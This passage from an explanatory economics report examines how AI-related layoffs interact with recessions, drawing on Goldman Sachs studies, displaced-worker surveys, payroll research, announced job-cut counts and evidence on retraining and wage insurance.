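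Recessions also harm people whose skills are in growing demand. Foote and Ryan found in *Labor-Market Polarization Over the Business Cycle* that American workers at all skill levels lose work at much the same times, and that highly skilled workers suffered particularly in the two most recent downturns they studied. If employers cut jobs in recessions mainly to replace routine workers, highly skilled workers should have been better protected.

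However, weak demand alone should cause only temporary losses. People eventually buy the cars they put off, and a factory that had only lost orders would then hire again. Routine jobs did not regain their share after any of the four recessions in Briggs's chart, so something else must have kept it down. Technology may have kept replacing routine jobs through the good years, as in the earlier example, or employers may have reorganised in a burst during the recession.

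Trade may also have reduced the number of routine jobs. Economists often treat machines and cheaper foreign labour as part of the same change because both replace routine work, and Hershbein and Kahn do too. A company that closes an American factory in a recession and has the goods made abroad permanently removes routine jobs without automating anything. The jobs in Briggs's chart include factory machine operators, so some of the drops, especially in 2001 and 2008, probably reflect production that moved overseas.

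Lichtenberg describes the chart as showing that the routine share fell in the 2020 recession and stayed down, although that recession began very differently from earlier ones. It lasted only two months and came from a pandemic that closed restaurants, hotels and shops. Much of the work lost in restaurants and hotels was not routine in the economists' sense, since serving customers or cleaning rooms is hard to reduce to rules, so the routine share might have risen. Its fall suggests that the pattern is not limited to slumps in manufacturing.

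The pandemic also gave firms reasons to change that an ordinary recession would not, as customers moved to online shopping and banking and employers had to operate with fewer people in the building. Some shop and office jobs may have disappeared for those reasons, even if managers were not waiting for a chance to cut costs. Total employment also recovered much faster than after 2008, so a lasting fall in the share of routine jobs can occur without a jobless recovery. The other studies end before 2020, so Briggs's chart is the only evidence here on the pandemic recession.

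### How often automation layoffs and recessions coincide

Even if all the net loss of routine jobs happens in recessions, most people who lose a job to technology may still lose it outside them. If employers lay off 50,000 people in an occupation and hire 50,000 others in the same year, total employment in that occupation does not change, but 50,000 people have still lost their jobs.

In the countries that Graetz and Michaels studied, about one year in six had a recession. If layoffs were equally common every year, about 17 percent of them would happen in recessions. Among the long-serving men in Davis and von Wachter's study, the share who lost a job in a mass layoff was 2.6 times as high in 1983 as in 1980. If layoffs from routine jobs rose that much in every recession year, about a third of them would happen in recessions. For half of them to happen in recessions, the layoff rate would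 have to be five times as high in recession years as in other years.

These figures understate the share of workers who face poor prospects, because unemployment stays high after a recession officially ends. But Briggs's occupation figures imply that technology eliminates many jobs without a downturn. National unemployment would have to rise by about six percentage points, more than it did in the recession of 2007 to 2009, for the recession effect to match the average 25 percent fall. Employers seem unable or unwilling to wait for a recession when a technology makes most of an occupation unnecessary, as digital cameras did for photo processing.

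Recent American figures are consistent with employers waiting, but also with AI not yet being able to replace many workers. In September 2026 employers laid off about 1 percent of their workers, a historically low rate. Goldman's economists expect AI to displace more people after 2027, Lichtenberg reported in November, and Briggs has estimated that it could eventually displace up to 9 percent of workers. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan expects less disruption because he thinks people will spend more time checking and supervising AI's output. A recession would help to decide between these views if employment in jobs that AI can do fell further than in other jobs that are normally just as sensitive to the economy, and did not recover.

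## Workers laid off from AI-exposed jobs since 2025

On 29 October 2026 Mei published Goldman's first results for people who had lost AI-exposed jobs. Lichtenberg reported that people who had lost such a job since the start of 2025 needed about one more month than other displaced workers to find work again. A year after the job loss, the share of them who were unemployed was also higher, by around 10 percentage points. Mei called these effects "comparable in magnitude" to those of earlier technologies, and the extra month is about the same as in the April study.

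Goldman Sachs's April 2026 study counted an occupation only if technology was shrinking it, while the October note counted any occupation in which AI could do many of the tasks, even if employers were still adding jobs. The October note also uses the government's Displaced Worker Survey, which can't follow workers for ten years.

### One-year results from a January survey

The government last ran the survey in January 2026, asking about jobs lost between January 2023 and December 2025. If layoffs were spread evenly through 2025, the average person who lost a job that year was interviewed about six and a half months later. Only those laid off in the first weeks of the year were interviewed at least a year after losing their jobs.

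Goldman could have calculated a one-year figure from such data in several ways. The survey records the year in which a job ended, so "a year later" could mean the January after a layoff in the previous calendar year. Goldman could also have followed some of the same people into later months, because the monthly survey returns to each household on a fixed schedule. Part of the January group answered again up to April 2026, which gives a full year for people laid off by April 2025. Or Mei could have used a statistical model to project how many would still be unemployed after twelve months.

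The meaning of the 10-point gap depends on whether it was measured after six months or a full year. Suppose two groups take an average of 16 and 20 weeks to find work, and within each group the chance of finding it stays the same from week to week. After 28 weeks, 17 percent of the faster group and 25 percent of the slower one would still be looking. After a year, the shares would be only 4 and 7 percent. A 10-point gap after a full year would therefore imply that some people from AI-exposed jobs were delayed by much more than a month, while the same gap after six months would be less surprising.

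The search times have a similar problem. Anyone laid off in October 2025 and back at work by January had searched for three months at most, and the longer searches that began that autumn had not ended. In the same example, among people who lost and found jobs within 2025, the two groups' searches would average about 10 and 11 weeks, so a real gap of four weeks would look like one week. If Mei counted only completed searches, the true delay is probably longer than a month.

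The sample of workers laid off in 2025 is also smaller than the full sample. Goldman analysed more than 15,000 displaced workers, who lost their jobs over ten years, from 2016 to 2025. If the losses were spread evenly, about 1,500 of these workers lost their jobs in 2025. If a quarter of those had AI-exposed jobs, the new results for that group would be based on fewer than 400 people. With unemployment rates of 35 percent in that group and 25 percent among the rest, the 10-point gap would have a margin of error of about 5.5 points either way. For people laid off by April 2025, the margin would be more than 9 points.

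The earlier years can still serve as a baseline. If people from the same occupations found work as quickly as anyone else before 2020, a gap in 2025 would be new, but if they were already slower, AI would be a poor explanation for the gap.

### AI exposure and the cause of a layoff

An AI-exposed worker can lose a job for reasons unrelated to AI. Mei's group includes both a marketing assistant whose agency loses its biggest client and one whose employer now writes its advertisements with a chatbot. The survey has no questions about technology, so it can't distinguish between them.

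Researchers also disagree about which jobs are exposed. In an analysis of recent studies, the research institute Brookings notes that several clerical occupations rank high on what AI could do but low on how much workers use it. Exposed occupations may also differ from others in ways such as how many people employers hired during the pandemic or how easily the work can be done from home. Brookings cites a study by Eckhardt and Goldschlag in which unemployment rose less in the more exposed occupations. That doesn't contradict Mei, since an occupation can have few layoffs and still be hard to get back into, but it makes a general collapse in these jobs unlikely.

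Danish records avoid part of the problem because they show which firms actually use AI. *AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026) combines a government survey of firms' technology with monthly wage records. It compares firms that first used AI in 2023 with firms that had not adopted it, measuring each firm's employment against its own earlier trend. By late 2025, employment at the adopters had fallen 11 percent further behind its earlier trend than employment at the non-adopters. The entire gap came from firms with the equivalent of fewer than 100 full-time staff.

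These firms mainly hired fewer people and did not increase layoffs. Their employment in AI-exposed occupations was 25 percent below trend, compared with 7 percent in other occupations. But across whole industries, Bonin and colleagues found that AI adoption explained only about a quarter of the employment lost in AI-exposed industries, so an industry's exposure to AI is not enough reason to attribute all of its lost employment to AI.

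AI could also explain Mei's result by slowing hiring. A marketing assistant who lost a job because a client left will take longer to find another if AI has reduced the number of assistants agencies need. AI would then have lengthened the search without causing the layoff. This is close to the mechanism Mei and Rindels proposed in April, in which technology lowers the value of a displaced worker's skills. However, employers may also be hiring fewer marketing assistants because they hired too many in 2021.

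### Workers over and under 35

People aged 35 and over who had lost AI-exposed jobs took about five weeks longer than other displaced workers to return to full-time work, while those under 35 took about three weeks longer. The younger workers also went through fewer temporary jobs before finding full-time work, and were less likely to hold a second job alongside it. Mei called their apparent flexibility "an encouraging sign", given fears about recent graduates, but cautioned that it was too early to judge differences by education or place.

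The split resembles the April finding that younger workers lost less, but age alone could produce it, because older people have more trouble after any layoff. In the official figures for all displaced workers who had held their job for at least three years, 73 percent of those aged 25 to 54 were working again by January 2026, compared with 57 percent of those aged 55 to 64.

It matters whether Mei compared older workers with other displaced workers of the same age. For example, displaced workers from other jobs might need 14 weeks to find full-time work if they are under 35 and 16 weeks if they are older, for an average of 15. If losing an AI-exposed job added four weeks at every age, the two AI-exposed groups would need 18 and 20 weeks. Compared with the average of 15, their delays would be three and five weeks, the figures Mei reported, even though AI exposure had delayed both groups equally.

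The two-week difference is also small for a sample of this size. If each age group contained about 190 people from AI-exposed jobs, and search times varied by around 15 weeks from person to person, the margin of error on the difference would be about three and a half weeks.

### Young people who were never hired

Mei's encouraging sign covers only young people who already had a job. The largest study of those looking for their first job is Stanford University's *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025). The researchers sorted occupations by AI exposure and tracked employment in each age group, using monthly payroll records from ADP, the largest payroll software provider in the United States.

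In an August 2026 update, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of 22 to 25 year olds in highly exposed occupations was about 19 percent below where it would have been if it had kept pace with less exposed ones. A year earlier, the shortfall was 15 percent. From November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, to June 2026, young workers' employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. For every 100 young workers each group had at the start, the more exposed group now had 89 and the less exposed group had 110, a difference of 19 percent relative to the less exposed group.

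The shortfall seems to come mainly from employers hiring fewer young people, rather than from more of them leaving or losing jobs. Goldman's method leaves out people who were never hired, so it would record no harm if AI closed off entry to an occupation and everyone already in it kept working.

Experienced workers showed no comparable shortfall. This is compatible with Mei's finding that older workers have more difficulty, because the payroll figures include all the experienced people who never lost a job. If employers keep nearly all their senior accountants, total employment stays steady even when the few they let go spend months looking for work. Employment rose among experienced workers in occupations that depend on knowledge gained through practice. Some of that knowledge may be hard to take to a different employer or occupation.

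Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their results as patterns, not estimates of what AI caused. The shortfall remains when they exclude technology firms and computer occupations, or adjust for remote work and exposure to higher interest rates. It is concentrated where people use AI to automate tasks, and it kept growing well after interest rates peaked. Its continued growth partly addresses research cited by Brookings, which found that job advertisements in exposed occupations began to fall in 2022, before ChatGPT, as interest rates rose.

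There are also reasons to think AI doesn't explain the whole 19 percent shortfall. The shortfall shrinks once the researchers account for education, and some of the trends began before many people used AI. The ADP records show larger gaps than national surveys do. Estimates that allow for changes in each firm's overall hiring are in the same direction but depend more than before on the exact method.

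Total employment has barely moved. Richardson reports in *Canaries Dashboard*, a monthly update of the payroll figures, that jobs in highly exposed occupations grew by 0.1 percent in the year to July 2026, compared with 1.1 percent in the least exposed ones.

### Displaced workers as a whole

On 27 August 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics published the official results of the survey Mei used. It counted 7.4 million people displaced from 2023 to 2025, up from 6.3 million in the previous survey, which covered 2021 to 2023. Nineteen percent of the more recent group were unemployed in January 2026, compared with 16 percent of the earlier group in January 2024.

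Pay after re-employment also got worse. Of the about 1.6 million long-serving workers who had moved from one full-time job to another, 49 percent at least matched their old pay, down from 62 percent. If the share had stayed at 62 percent, roughly 200,000 more would have avoided a pay cut.

A weaker job market can explain this decline without AI. In 2021 and 2022 employers were short of staff and raised pay quickly, so workers who lost a job could replace their wage unusually easily. By 2025 employers were hiring much less. The figure also covers workers in all occupations, including factory workers and shop assistants, and manufacturing alone accounted for 19 percent of the long-serving workers displaced.

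Results for displaced workers were mostly similar across kinds of work, which suggests that AI exposure is not a serious handicap. Long-serving workers displaced from sales and office occupations, which include much of the clerical work that AI could do, had a re-employment rate of 69 percent, the highest of any major group, although the differences between groups were small. In the information industry, which includes software publishing, the rate rose to 77 percent. The one exception is professional and related occupations, where the share of displaced workers who were unemployed rose to 20 percent.

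These categories are too broad to refute Mei. Office work includes receptionists as well as data-entry clerks, and most of the people in the figures lost their jobs in 2023 or 2024, before the period Mei studied. The figures also leave out anyone with less than three years in the job. Still, a 10-point effect on a large share of office workers should be visible even in broad groups, so either the effect is recent or the exposed group is fairly small.

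### Layoffs that employers attribute to AI

A more direct way to find AI layoffs is to count the job cuts that employers attribute to AI. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas does this every month from company announcements. Its latest *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026) counts 75,321 announced job cuts in November, up from 43,994 in October. Employers attributed 20,992 of the November cuts, or 28 percent, to AI, according to 中财网's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026). From January to November, they attributed 142,393 cuts to AI, which was 21 percent of all cuts and 160 percent more than in the same months of 2025.

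The number of layoffs attributed to AI varies widely from month to month. It was 142 in December 2025, but from March AI was the leading reason given for layoffs for five months. The count had fallen to 3,462 by August, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas's *August Challenger Report* (2026), and the running totals imply only about 1,300 in October. A few large companies can therefore determine whether a month's count is low or high. Goldman's own tally was 208,000 layoffs from May 2023 to October 2026, according to Wilkins's *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (2026).

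Announced job cuts may not all become layoffs. The consumer goods company Procter & Gamble plans to use automation to cut its supply-chain workforce by 20 to 30 percent by 2030, and could make some of those cuts by not replacing people who leave. Companies may also give a reason for layoffs that isn't the real one. Brookings notes that a chief executive can more proudly blame AI for layoffs than admit to having hired too many people after the pandemic. A year ago, Goldman's economists similarly judged AI's part in layoffs across the economy to be modest and unproven, according to *What CEOs say about AI and what they mean about layoffs* (Lichtenberg, 2025).

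One way to test such claims is to check whether a company's plan names the work AI changes, as the outplacement firm Challenger and the labour-data firm Lightcast say it must, according to Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026). Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026) reported that Andy Challenger, the outplacement firm's chief revenue officer, said consumer goods makers and insurers were now citing AI and linking it to long-term plans for how the work gets done. The November announcements may therefore be more credible than earlier ones by that standard.

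Employers may also fail to mention AI when it played a part, especially if they fear bad publicity or are too small to make announcements. But these counts are far smaller than Mei's group. The 160 percent increase implies that employers attributed about 55,000 cuts to AI in 2025, while the official survey implies that they displaced around 2.5 million people a year. Employers would then have blamed AI for only about 2 percent of displacements. If a quarter of displaced workers had AI-exposed jobs, these cases would make up less than a tenth of that group, even if all of them came from exposed jobs. Most of the people in Mei's results probably lost their jobs for some other stated reason.

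### A growing economy with little hiring

Few Americans are losing their jobs for any reason. Lichtenberg reported in November that the four-week average of new claims for unemployment benefits was at its lowest since records began. Inland News Today reported that unemployment was 4.1 percent in October.

| | Figure | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Announced job cuts attributed to AI | 20,992 | November 2026 |
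| Layoffs, all reasons | 1.6 million (1.0% of jobs) | September 2026 |
| Hires | 5.4 million (3.4% of jobs) | September 2026 |
| New claims for unemployment benefit, four-week average | 195,000 a week | to 7 November 2026 |
| Unemployment rate | 4.1% | October 2026 |
| Change in payroll employment | +162,000 | August 2026 |

Employers attributed an average of about 13,000 job cuts a month to AI from January to November, less than 1 percent of a typical month's layoffs. Even if employers had named AI in only one of every five cuts it caused, AI would account for about 4 percent of layoffs. Announced cuts of all kinds were 41 percent lower than in the first eleven months of 2025.

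Low layoffs do little to help people who have already lost a job, because they depend on hiring, which is weak. Payrolls still grew by 162,000 in August, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026), but Lichtenberg described hiring as stagnant. Unemployment can stay near 4 percent in such a market because so few people become unemployed, even if those who do stay unemployed longer.

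Mei's new results include no one who lost a job in a recession, so they can't show whether a downturn widens the gap for AI as it did for earlier technologies. Goldman's ten-year sample includes the 2020 recession, but that came before the current AI systems and hit restaurants and hotels much harder than office work that people could do from home. To test this, researchers will need to compare Mei's group with people laid off from AI-exposed jobs in a future recession.

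Hiring was slow in 2025, so that group also doesn't fully represent workers displaced in normal times. Recessions prolong job searches partly because employers fill fewer vacancies, and people displaced in 2025 already faced some of that. Adding the three extra weeks that Mei and Rindels found for past recessions to the extra month from October could therefore count part of the same harm twice.

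## A recession that coincides with AI layoffs

The United States has not yet had a recession and a wave of AI layoffs at the same time, so their combined effect is hypothetical. Goldman Sachs expects AI to displace about 15 million American workers over ten years. If spread evenly, these job losses would add less than one percentage point to unemployment in any year. The harm would be greater if many of them came during a recession, because more people would be looking for work at once and would take longer to find it.

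### Goldman's displacement forecasts

Briggs and a colleague, Sarah Dong, first estimated that AI could displace 6 to 7 percent of workers if employers adopted it widely, according to Goldman Sachs' *How Will AI Affect the Global Workforce?* (2025). This central estimate assumes AI eventually raises labour productivity by about 15 percent. Other assumptions gave estimates from 3 to 14 percent, or roughly 5 million to 24 million people.

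In June 2026 Briggs raised the estimate to about 9 percent, or 15 million people, with the same productivity assumption. He had changed the method, according to PYMNTS's *Goldman Sachs Says AI Will Eliminate 15 Million US Jobs* (2026). The earlier figure was based on the number of people unemployed at one time, and the new one on the number who leave their jobs. Someone who loses a job in March and starts another in April counts fully in the new figure but would barely affect the earlier one. In the past, each 1 percent gain in productivity from technology raised the share of workers leaving their jobs by 0.5 to 0.6 percentage points over two years. A 15 percent gain therefore implies that another 7.5 to 9 percent of workers would leave their jobs.

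According to Zhao, these departures include resignations as well as layoffs, so fewer than 15 million workers would be displaced in the usual sense. Fifteen million is also small compared with ordinary turnover. American employers already lay off about 1.6 million people a month, which adds up to 15 million in a little over nine months. In a June 2026 Goldman Sachs podcast, Briggs said that about 30 million jobs appear each year and 29 million disappear. If AI displaced 1.5 million workers a year, a 5 percent rise in job creation would create enough new jobs for them.

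Briggs therefore forecasts a modest effect on unemployment. The 2025 estimate was half a percentage point, and Goldman Sachs' *How Will AI Affect the US Labor Market?* (2026) puts it at 0.6 points. The June forecast was less than one point in any year, provided that the job losses are spread over ten years and most people find new work within a year. Briggs warned each time that faster adoption would have larger effects.

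### Why the timing of layoffs matters

The number of people unemployed at any moment depends on how many lose their jobs and how long each of them searches:

number unemployed = number displaced per year × average search in years

A recession can increase both. Suppose 5 million of the 15 million lose their jobs during two years of recession and weak hiring, and the other 10 million lose theirs over the remaining eight years. Employers would then displace 2.5 million people a year during the recession and weak hiring, and 1.25 million a year the rest of the time. A doubling is plausible, since the share of long-serving men who lost a job in a mass layoff more than doubled between 1980 and 1983.

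The table compares this slump with an even pace. The search times are the invented ones from the earlier example of technology-displaced workers.

| | Even pace, normal times | Two-year slump |
|---|---|---|
| Displaced per year | 1.5 million | 2.5 million |
| Average search | 16 weeks | 27 weeks |
| Unemployed at any moment | 460,000 | 1.3 million |
| Share of the labour force | 0.3% | 0.8% |

Displacement rises by two thirds, but the number unemployed almost triples. These people would add to those the recession put out of work for other reasons.

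Briggs's historical estimates imply a larger effect. If a 15 percent productivity gain displaces 15 million people, a gain of about 5 percent would displace 5 million, which works out to 2.5 percent a year over the two-year slump. When unemployment was already rising, each 1 percent gain has added roughly 0.4 to 0.6 points to it, so each year's gain would add 1 to 1.5 points. If the gains came at an even pace in normal times, the figure would be about half a point. These estimates are higher than the table's partly because they include people who can't find work when firms hire less, even if AI did not take their last job.

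In the extreme case, all the layoffs would happen at once. Briggs and Dong estimated in 2025 that 2.5 percent of employment would be at risk if employers extended the AI uses of that time across the whole economy. AEI, an American think tank, calculated that losing those jobs overnight would put 4.2 million people out of work, as many as in a serious recession, but considered such a sudden change impossible.

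### What the April figures imply for five million people

Mei and Rindels found that a recession added three weeks to the gap in time unemployed between workers displaced by technology and other displaced workers. For 5 million people, that is 15 million weeks, or about 290,000 years of work. At $60,000 a year, the lost pay would be about $17 billion. The five-point increases in the other two gaps would mean 250,000 more people returning to unemployment and 250,000 more leaving the labour force. Some people would do both, so the two figures can't be added together.

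This calculation excludes the recession penalty that all displaced workers share, which is most of the damage. Counting all 11 extra weeks of searching from the earlier example, instead of 3, would raise the total from 290,000 years of work to more than a million.

The lasting loss of pay could be larger still. Davis and von Wachter's results imply that losing a long-held job in a recession costs a worker about 0.9 years of earnings more than losing it in an expansion. For 5 million people earning $60,000 each, the extra loss would be $270 billion over twenty years. That is probably too high, because many of them would have been in their jobs for only a year or two.

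The recession figures may not hold at this scale either. Given the margin of error from the earlier example, the true effect on 5 million people could range from 200,000 fewer people returning to unemployment to 700,000 more.

A larger sample would not solve the problem of scale. A few thousand typists who lost their jobs could look for other office work without making it much harder for anyone else to find. Five million people displaced by AI would compete with each other and with everyone else looking for work. If AI also reduced hiring in the occupations they would normally move to, they would have fewer options than workers displaced by earlier technologies.

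The search times of other displaced workers would then rise too, and a study like Mei and Rindels's would miss that shared harm.

### Why unemployment can recover before pay does

Goldman's economists have found that the rise in unemployment after a technological advance disappears within about two years, while Mei and Rindels found earnings losses that last ten years. These findings are compatible because the unemployment rate only measures the share of the labour force looking for a job. It no longer counts someone who takes simpler work at lower pay or gives up looking.

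Suppose 1,000 bookkeepers lose jobs that paid $60,000 a year. Two years later, 900 are working for $55,000, 60 have left the labour force and 40 are still looking. Their unemployment rate is 4.3 percent (40 out of the 940 still in the labour force), close to the recent national rate. But the group's total earnings have fallen by $10.5 million a year, or 17.5 percent.

The two-year figure also describes the effect of a single advance. If employers find new uses for AI every year, more people will lose their jobs as those laid off earlier find work, and unemployment could stay a little above normal throughout the transition. A deep recession can delay the recovery further. After the recession that began in 2007, American unemployment took about a decade to return to its earlier level.

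### From layoffs to lower spending and back

People who lose their pay spend less, and the shops, restaurants and builders that lose their custom may then lay off workers too. If each layoff leads to r more in this way, the eventual total is:

total layoffs = first layoffs ÷ (1 − r)

With r at 0.3, for example, 100 layoffs lead to 30 more, those 30 lead to 9 more, and so on, for a total of about 143. Five million layoffs would become about 7.1 million, or 10 million with r at 0.5. Savings, unemployment benefits and a partner's wages lower r because they let people keep spending. Fear raises r because people who still have jobs may also spend less.

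Debt can make the spiral worse. Gita Gopinath, then the second most senior official at the International Monetary Fund, warned in a May 2024 speech, *Crisis Amplifier?*, that record numbers of unemployed people might struggle to repay their loans. Banks that lose money on those loans may lend less, including to people and firms that are still doing well.

Layoffs caused by automation differ from ordinary recession layoffs. A factory that cuts staff because orders have fallen produces less, but a firm that replaces its invoice clerks with software sends out as many invoices as before. The wages it saves become profit, payments to the software supplier or lower prices for customers. Total spending need not fall if the people who receive this money spend it, but in a recession they are more likely to save it or pay off debt.

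Investment is the largest offset at present. Goldman expects global AI investment to rise from $1.1 trillion in 2026 to $1.8 trillion in 2027, according to 东方财富网's *高盛预计2027年全球经济增长2.8%* (2026). Some of that money pays for builders, electricians and equipment, and construction jobs connected with data centres grew by 216,000 between 2022 and March 2026. But few laid-off accountants can become electricians quickly. Evan Tylenda, a Goldman analyst, made the same point about the roughly 500,000 extra workers the United States will need by 2030 to meet growing demand for power.

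Investment in AI could also collapse. 赵 reports that Goldman calculated that AI's users would have to spend about $1 trillion a year on it to produce the profits that investors seem to expect, judging by share prices. If AI saves employers too little labour to justify that spending, investors may stop paying for data centres. 凤凰网's *华尔街大行预测2027年美国GDP增速降至1.9%至2.5%* (2026) reports a warning from Bank of America economists that such a collapse would hurt share prices, consumer spending and jobs. A recession could therefore begin because AI had disappointed investors, and employers could still cut staff during it by using the AI tools they already had.

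Lower prices help if they lead customers to buy more of the same product or of something else. Tawil (2026), in *The AI Labor Debate*, gives the example of a shop that replaces four cashiers with four self-checkout machines and one attendant. If customers buy the same amount as before, the shop needs three fewer people. Any savings passed on to customers may create jobs elsewhere, but this takes time, and customers who are worried about their own jobs may keep the money.

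The U.S. Federal Reserve could cut interest rates to encourage borrowing and spending. In March, Briggs said that it might do so if employers brought AI layoffs forward. In November, however, Goldman expected it to raise rates that December and again in March 2027, and not to cut them until December 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Goldman Sees Global Economic Growth Reaching 2.8% in 2027* (2026). Higher rates would leave more room for cuts in a later recession, but the Federal Reserve might hesitate to cut while inflation was still above its 2 percent target. Large layoffs would probably reduce inflation by holding down wages. Even if the Federal Reserve then cut rates, cheaper loans would help builders waiting for orders more than bookkeepers whose skills had lost value.

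Briggs does not expect permanent job losses, mainly because new kinds of work emerge. He estimates that technology, by creating new positions, has driven about 85 percent of job growth over the past 80 years. Job creation would have to rise 5 percent to absorb 1.5 million displaced workers a year. But in the slump it would have to absorb 2.5 million a year, which would require a rise of more than 8 percent while firms were cutting back on hiring.

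### Whether AI would deepen a recession

Briggs is optimistic about the long run but warns that AI could amplify the business cycle. Slower hiring alone would make a recession worse, even if managers did not deliberately delay layoffs until one began. He also thinks most of AI's effect is still to come. Zhao reports that only 23 percent of American establishments have made AI part of some regular work, and that most of those could use it more widely. Goldman considers the transition manageable if the economy stays healthy.

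Gopinath gave a broader version of this warning two years earlier. She argued that firms wait until profits fall to lay off workers whom automation has made less valuable, and that AI could make the next round of layoffs larger because it can do skilled office work in addition to routine tasks. She put the share of jobs at risk of replacement in advanced economies at 30 percent, more than three times the share Goldman expects AI to displace.

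The speech also describes dangers outside the labour market. AI trading systems faced with unfamiliar conditions might all sell risky assets at once, and the falling prices would seem to confirm the decision to sell. Firms that relied on AI to plan production might all make the same forecasting mistakes at the same time, causing shortages and sudden cuts in output. Either could turn a mild recession into a serious one, even if AI replaced no more workers.

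Gopinath, citing Jaimovich and Siu, said that nearly 90 percent of automation-related job losses since the mid-1980s had come in the first year of a recession. Their work, however, covers routine jobs lost for any reason. She blamed the loss of routine jobs for slow recoveries in both Western Europe and the United States, but Graetz and Michaels found little sign that technology had slowed recoveries outside the United States. Gopinath called the danger a significant risk but said she was not predicting it. She has since warned that job losses could far exceed those after 2008 if a recession comes in the next few years, according to New India Abroad's *Gita Gopinath warns AI could deepen job losses*.

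### Whether AI layoffs could start one

Some people expect AI to cause mass unemployment even if the economy is healthy when the layoffs begin. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs and raise unemployment to 10 to 20 percent within one to five years. The low end of that range is about where American unemployment peaked in 2009.

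Tawil sets out the best arguments for this view. AI is improving at many kinds of office work at once, so a displaced worker may find that AI is also doing the similar jobs they could have moved to. In one OpenAI test of tasks that took professionals an average of seven hours, expert judges rated work by GPT 5.4, a model released in March 2026, at least as good as the professionals' work 83 percent of the time. Competition could also keep employers from delaying layoffs. A law firm that wants to keep its junior staff may have to cut them if a new rival uses AI to charge half as much. Laid-off workers would then spend less, which could cause the recession.

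Layoffs alone would have to be very fast to cause a serious rise in unemployment. To add 4.2 million people to unemployment when each takes 16 weeks to find work, AI would have to displace nearly 14 million a year, nine times Goldman's even pace. If r were 0.3, lost spending would reduce the number needed by about 30 percent. Slow hiring would reduce it more. If employers hired so little that displaced workers took a full year to find jobs, AI would have to displace only 4.2 million a year, less than three times the even pace.

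So far, hiring has been weak but layoffs have stayed low. Lichtenberg reported that Amodei has since emphasised that people whose jobs are mostly automated may all work on the part that remains. The number of jobs that survive depends on demand. If automating 90 percent of a job lets customers buy ten times as much of the work, employment need not fall. If they buy only twice as much, four fifths of the workers are no longer needed.

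### Smaller losses or slower change

MIT economist Daron Acemoglu expects AI to eliminate fewer jobs over the next five years. In the Goldman podcast, he put the net loss at "less than two to four percent" and expected slightly more layoffs or slower hiring in 2027. He argued that most employers need reliable applications built on top of AI models, and that few exist outside programming. He thought the jobs most at risk were in customer service and back-office work, which together employ 8 to 9 million Americans.

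Acemoglu's figure counts jobs lost minus jobs created, so it is less reassuring than it looks beside Briggs's 9 percent. If AI displaced 9 percent of workers and new jobs absorbed them all, Briggs would be right and the net loss would be zero. A net loss of 2 percent would leave more than 3 million fewer jobs. Acemoglu also says no economic law guarantees enough new jobs, and points out that since 1980 the economy has created fewer jobs for people without a degree than it did before. He expects larger losses over 10 to 15 years if companies keep investing in AI that replaces workers instead of AI that helps them.

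Neil Thompson, also at MIT, expects gradual change because an AI system that can do a task in principle may still lack the data it needs or cost too much to run. A medical receptionist's work, for example, depends on private records that a firm cannot simply hand to a new system. Large businesses will probably automate first, and many small ones much later. Thompson compares AI's progress to a rising tide rather than a crashing wave, since workers and employers can see it coming and prepare.

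But gradual progress in AI can still lead to sudden layoffs. If an insurer needs 2 percent fewer claims clerks each year but cuts none for five years, it can lay off a tenth of them in one bad quarter. Thompson's argument is stronger if workers use the warning to move to other work before the layoffs, as many Swedes in shrinking occupations did.

Narayanan and his Princeton colleague Sayash Kapoor expect the economic effects of AI to take decades. They argue that AI's capabilities have improved much faster than its reliability. If a system makes one mistake in every hundred documents and nobody knows which one is wrong, someone may have to check all hundred. They found that OpenAI's models from late 2025 were only modestly more reliable than those from a year and a half earlier. Newer models may have narrowed the gap between capability and reliability, but firms would still have to reorganise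 their work around them.

How quickly firms adopt AI also determines how many layoffs they could postpone until a recession. Suppose employers postpone two thirds of the job cuts that AI makes possible. If AI made 15 million jobs unnecessary over ten years, employers would have postponed 3 million cuts after three years. If the same change took thirty years, they would have postponed only 1 million. Slow adoption would therefore make the next recession less dangerous even if Briggs is right about how employers behave.

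### Goldman's outlook for 2027

Goldman's economists do not forecast a recession in 2027. They expect the American economy to grow by 2.4 percent, and forecasts from several large banks range from 1.9 to 2.5 percent, compared with 2.6 percent in 2026. Goldman's economists expect layoffs and hiring to stay low for another year and AI to displace more workers after that. David Mericle, the bank's chief US economist, does not expect the larger effect on jobs before 2028, 凤凰网 reports.

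The banks' forecasts depend heavily on AI investment. JPMorgan's economists expect this investment to slow without doing much damage, but they compare the economy to an aircraft with a single engine. Goldman also thinks growth is more likely to fall short of its forecast than to exceed it. EconoTimes lists three dangers: higher energy costs because of tension over Iran, government deficits that push up long-term interest rates, and disappointing AI investment.

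A recession in 2027 would come before Goldman expects AI to displace many workers, so the number affected would depend on how many planned job cuts employers brought forward. By 2029 or 2030, more firms would probably have AI systems in place and could cut staff without first reorganising their work. But if they had made many of those cuts while the economy was growing, fewer would be left to make in the recession, and more of the people affected would already have found other jobs.

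## Retraining, wage insurance and unemployment benefits

Governments can pay for laid-off workers to retrain, top up their wages if they take a lower-paid job, or extend their unemployment benefits. The evidence on training is mixed. An American programme for people who lost jobs to foreign trade seems to have raised their earnings by about $50,000 over ten years, but a national experiment found no clear gain within three years from offering job seekers federally funded training. Wage insurance helped older workers return to work sooner and may have paid for itself, but few people have ever been eligible.

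### Goldman's retraining result

Lichtenberg reported that workers who took a vocational or technical course within three years of losing their job had about 2 percentage points more wage growth over the following decade. They were also 10 percentage points less likely to become unemployed again. Mei and Rindels, whom Wallace quotes, say that retrained workers tend to move up into jobs that need advanced skills and are less exposed to later automation.

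For someone earning $50,000, the extra growth is worth $1,000 a year by the end of the decade, a fifth of the $5,000 gap between technology-displaced workers and people who never lost a job. The ten-point reduction in unemployment risk is more impressive. It is twice the amount by which a recession widened the gap between technology-displaced and other displaced workers. However, the press reports don't give a separate retraining result for people who lost their jobs in a recession.

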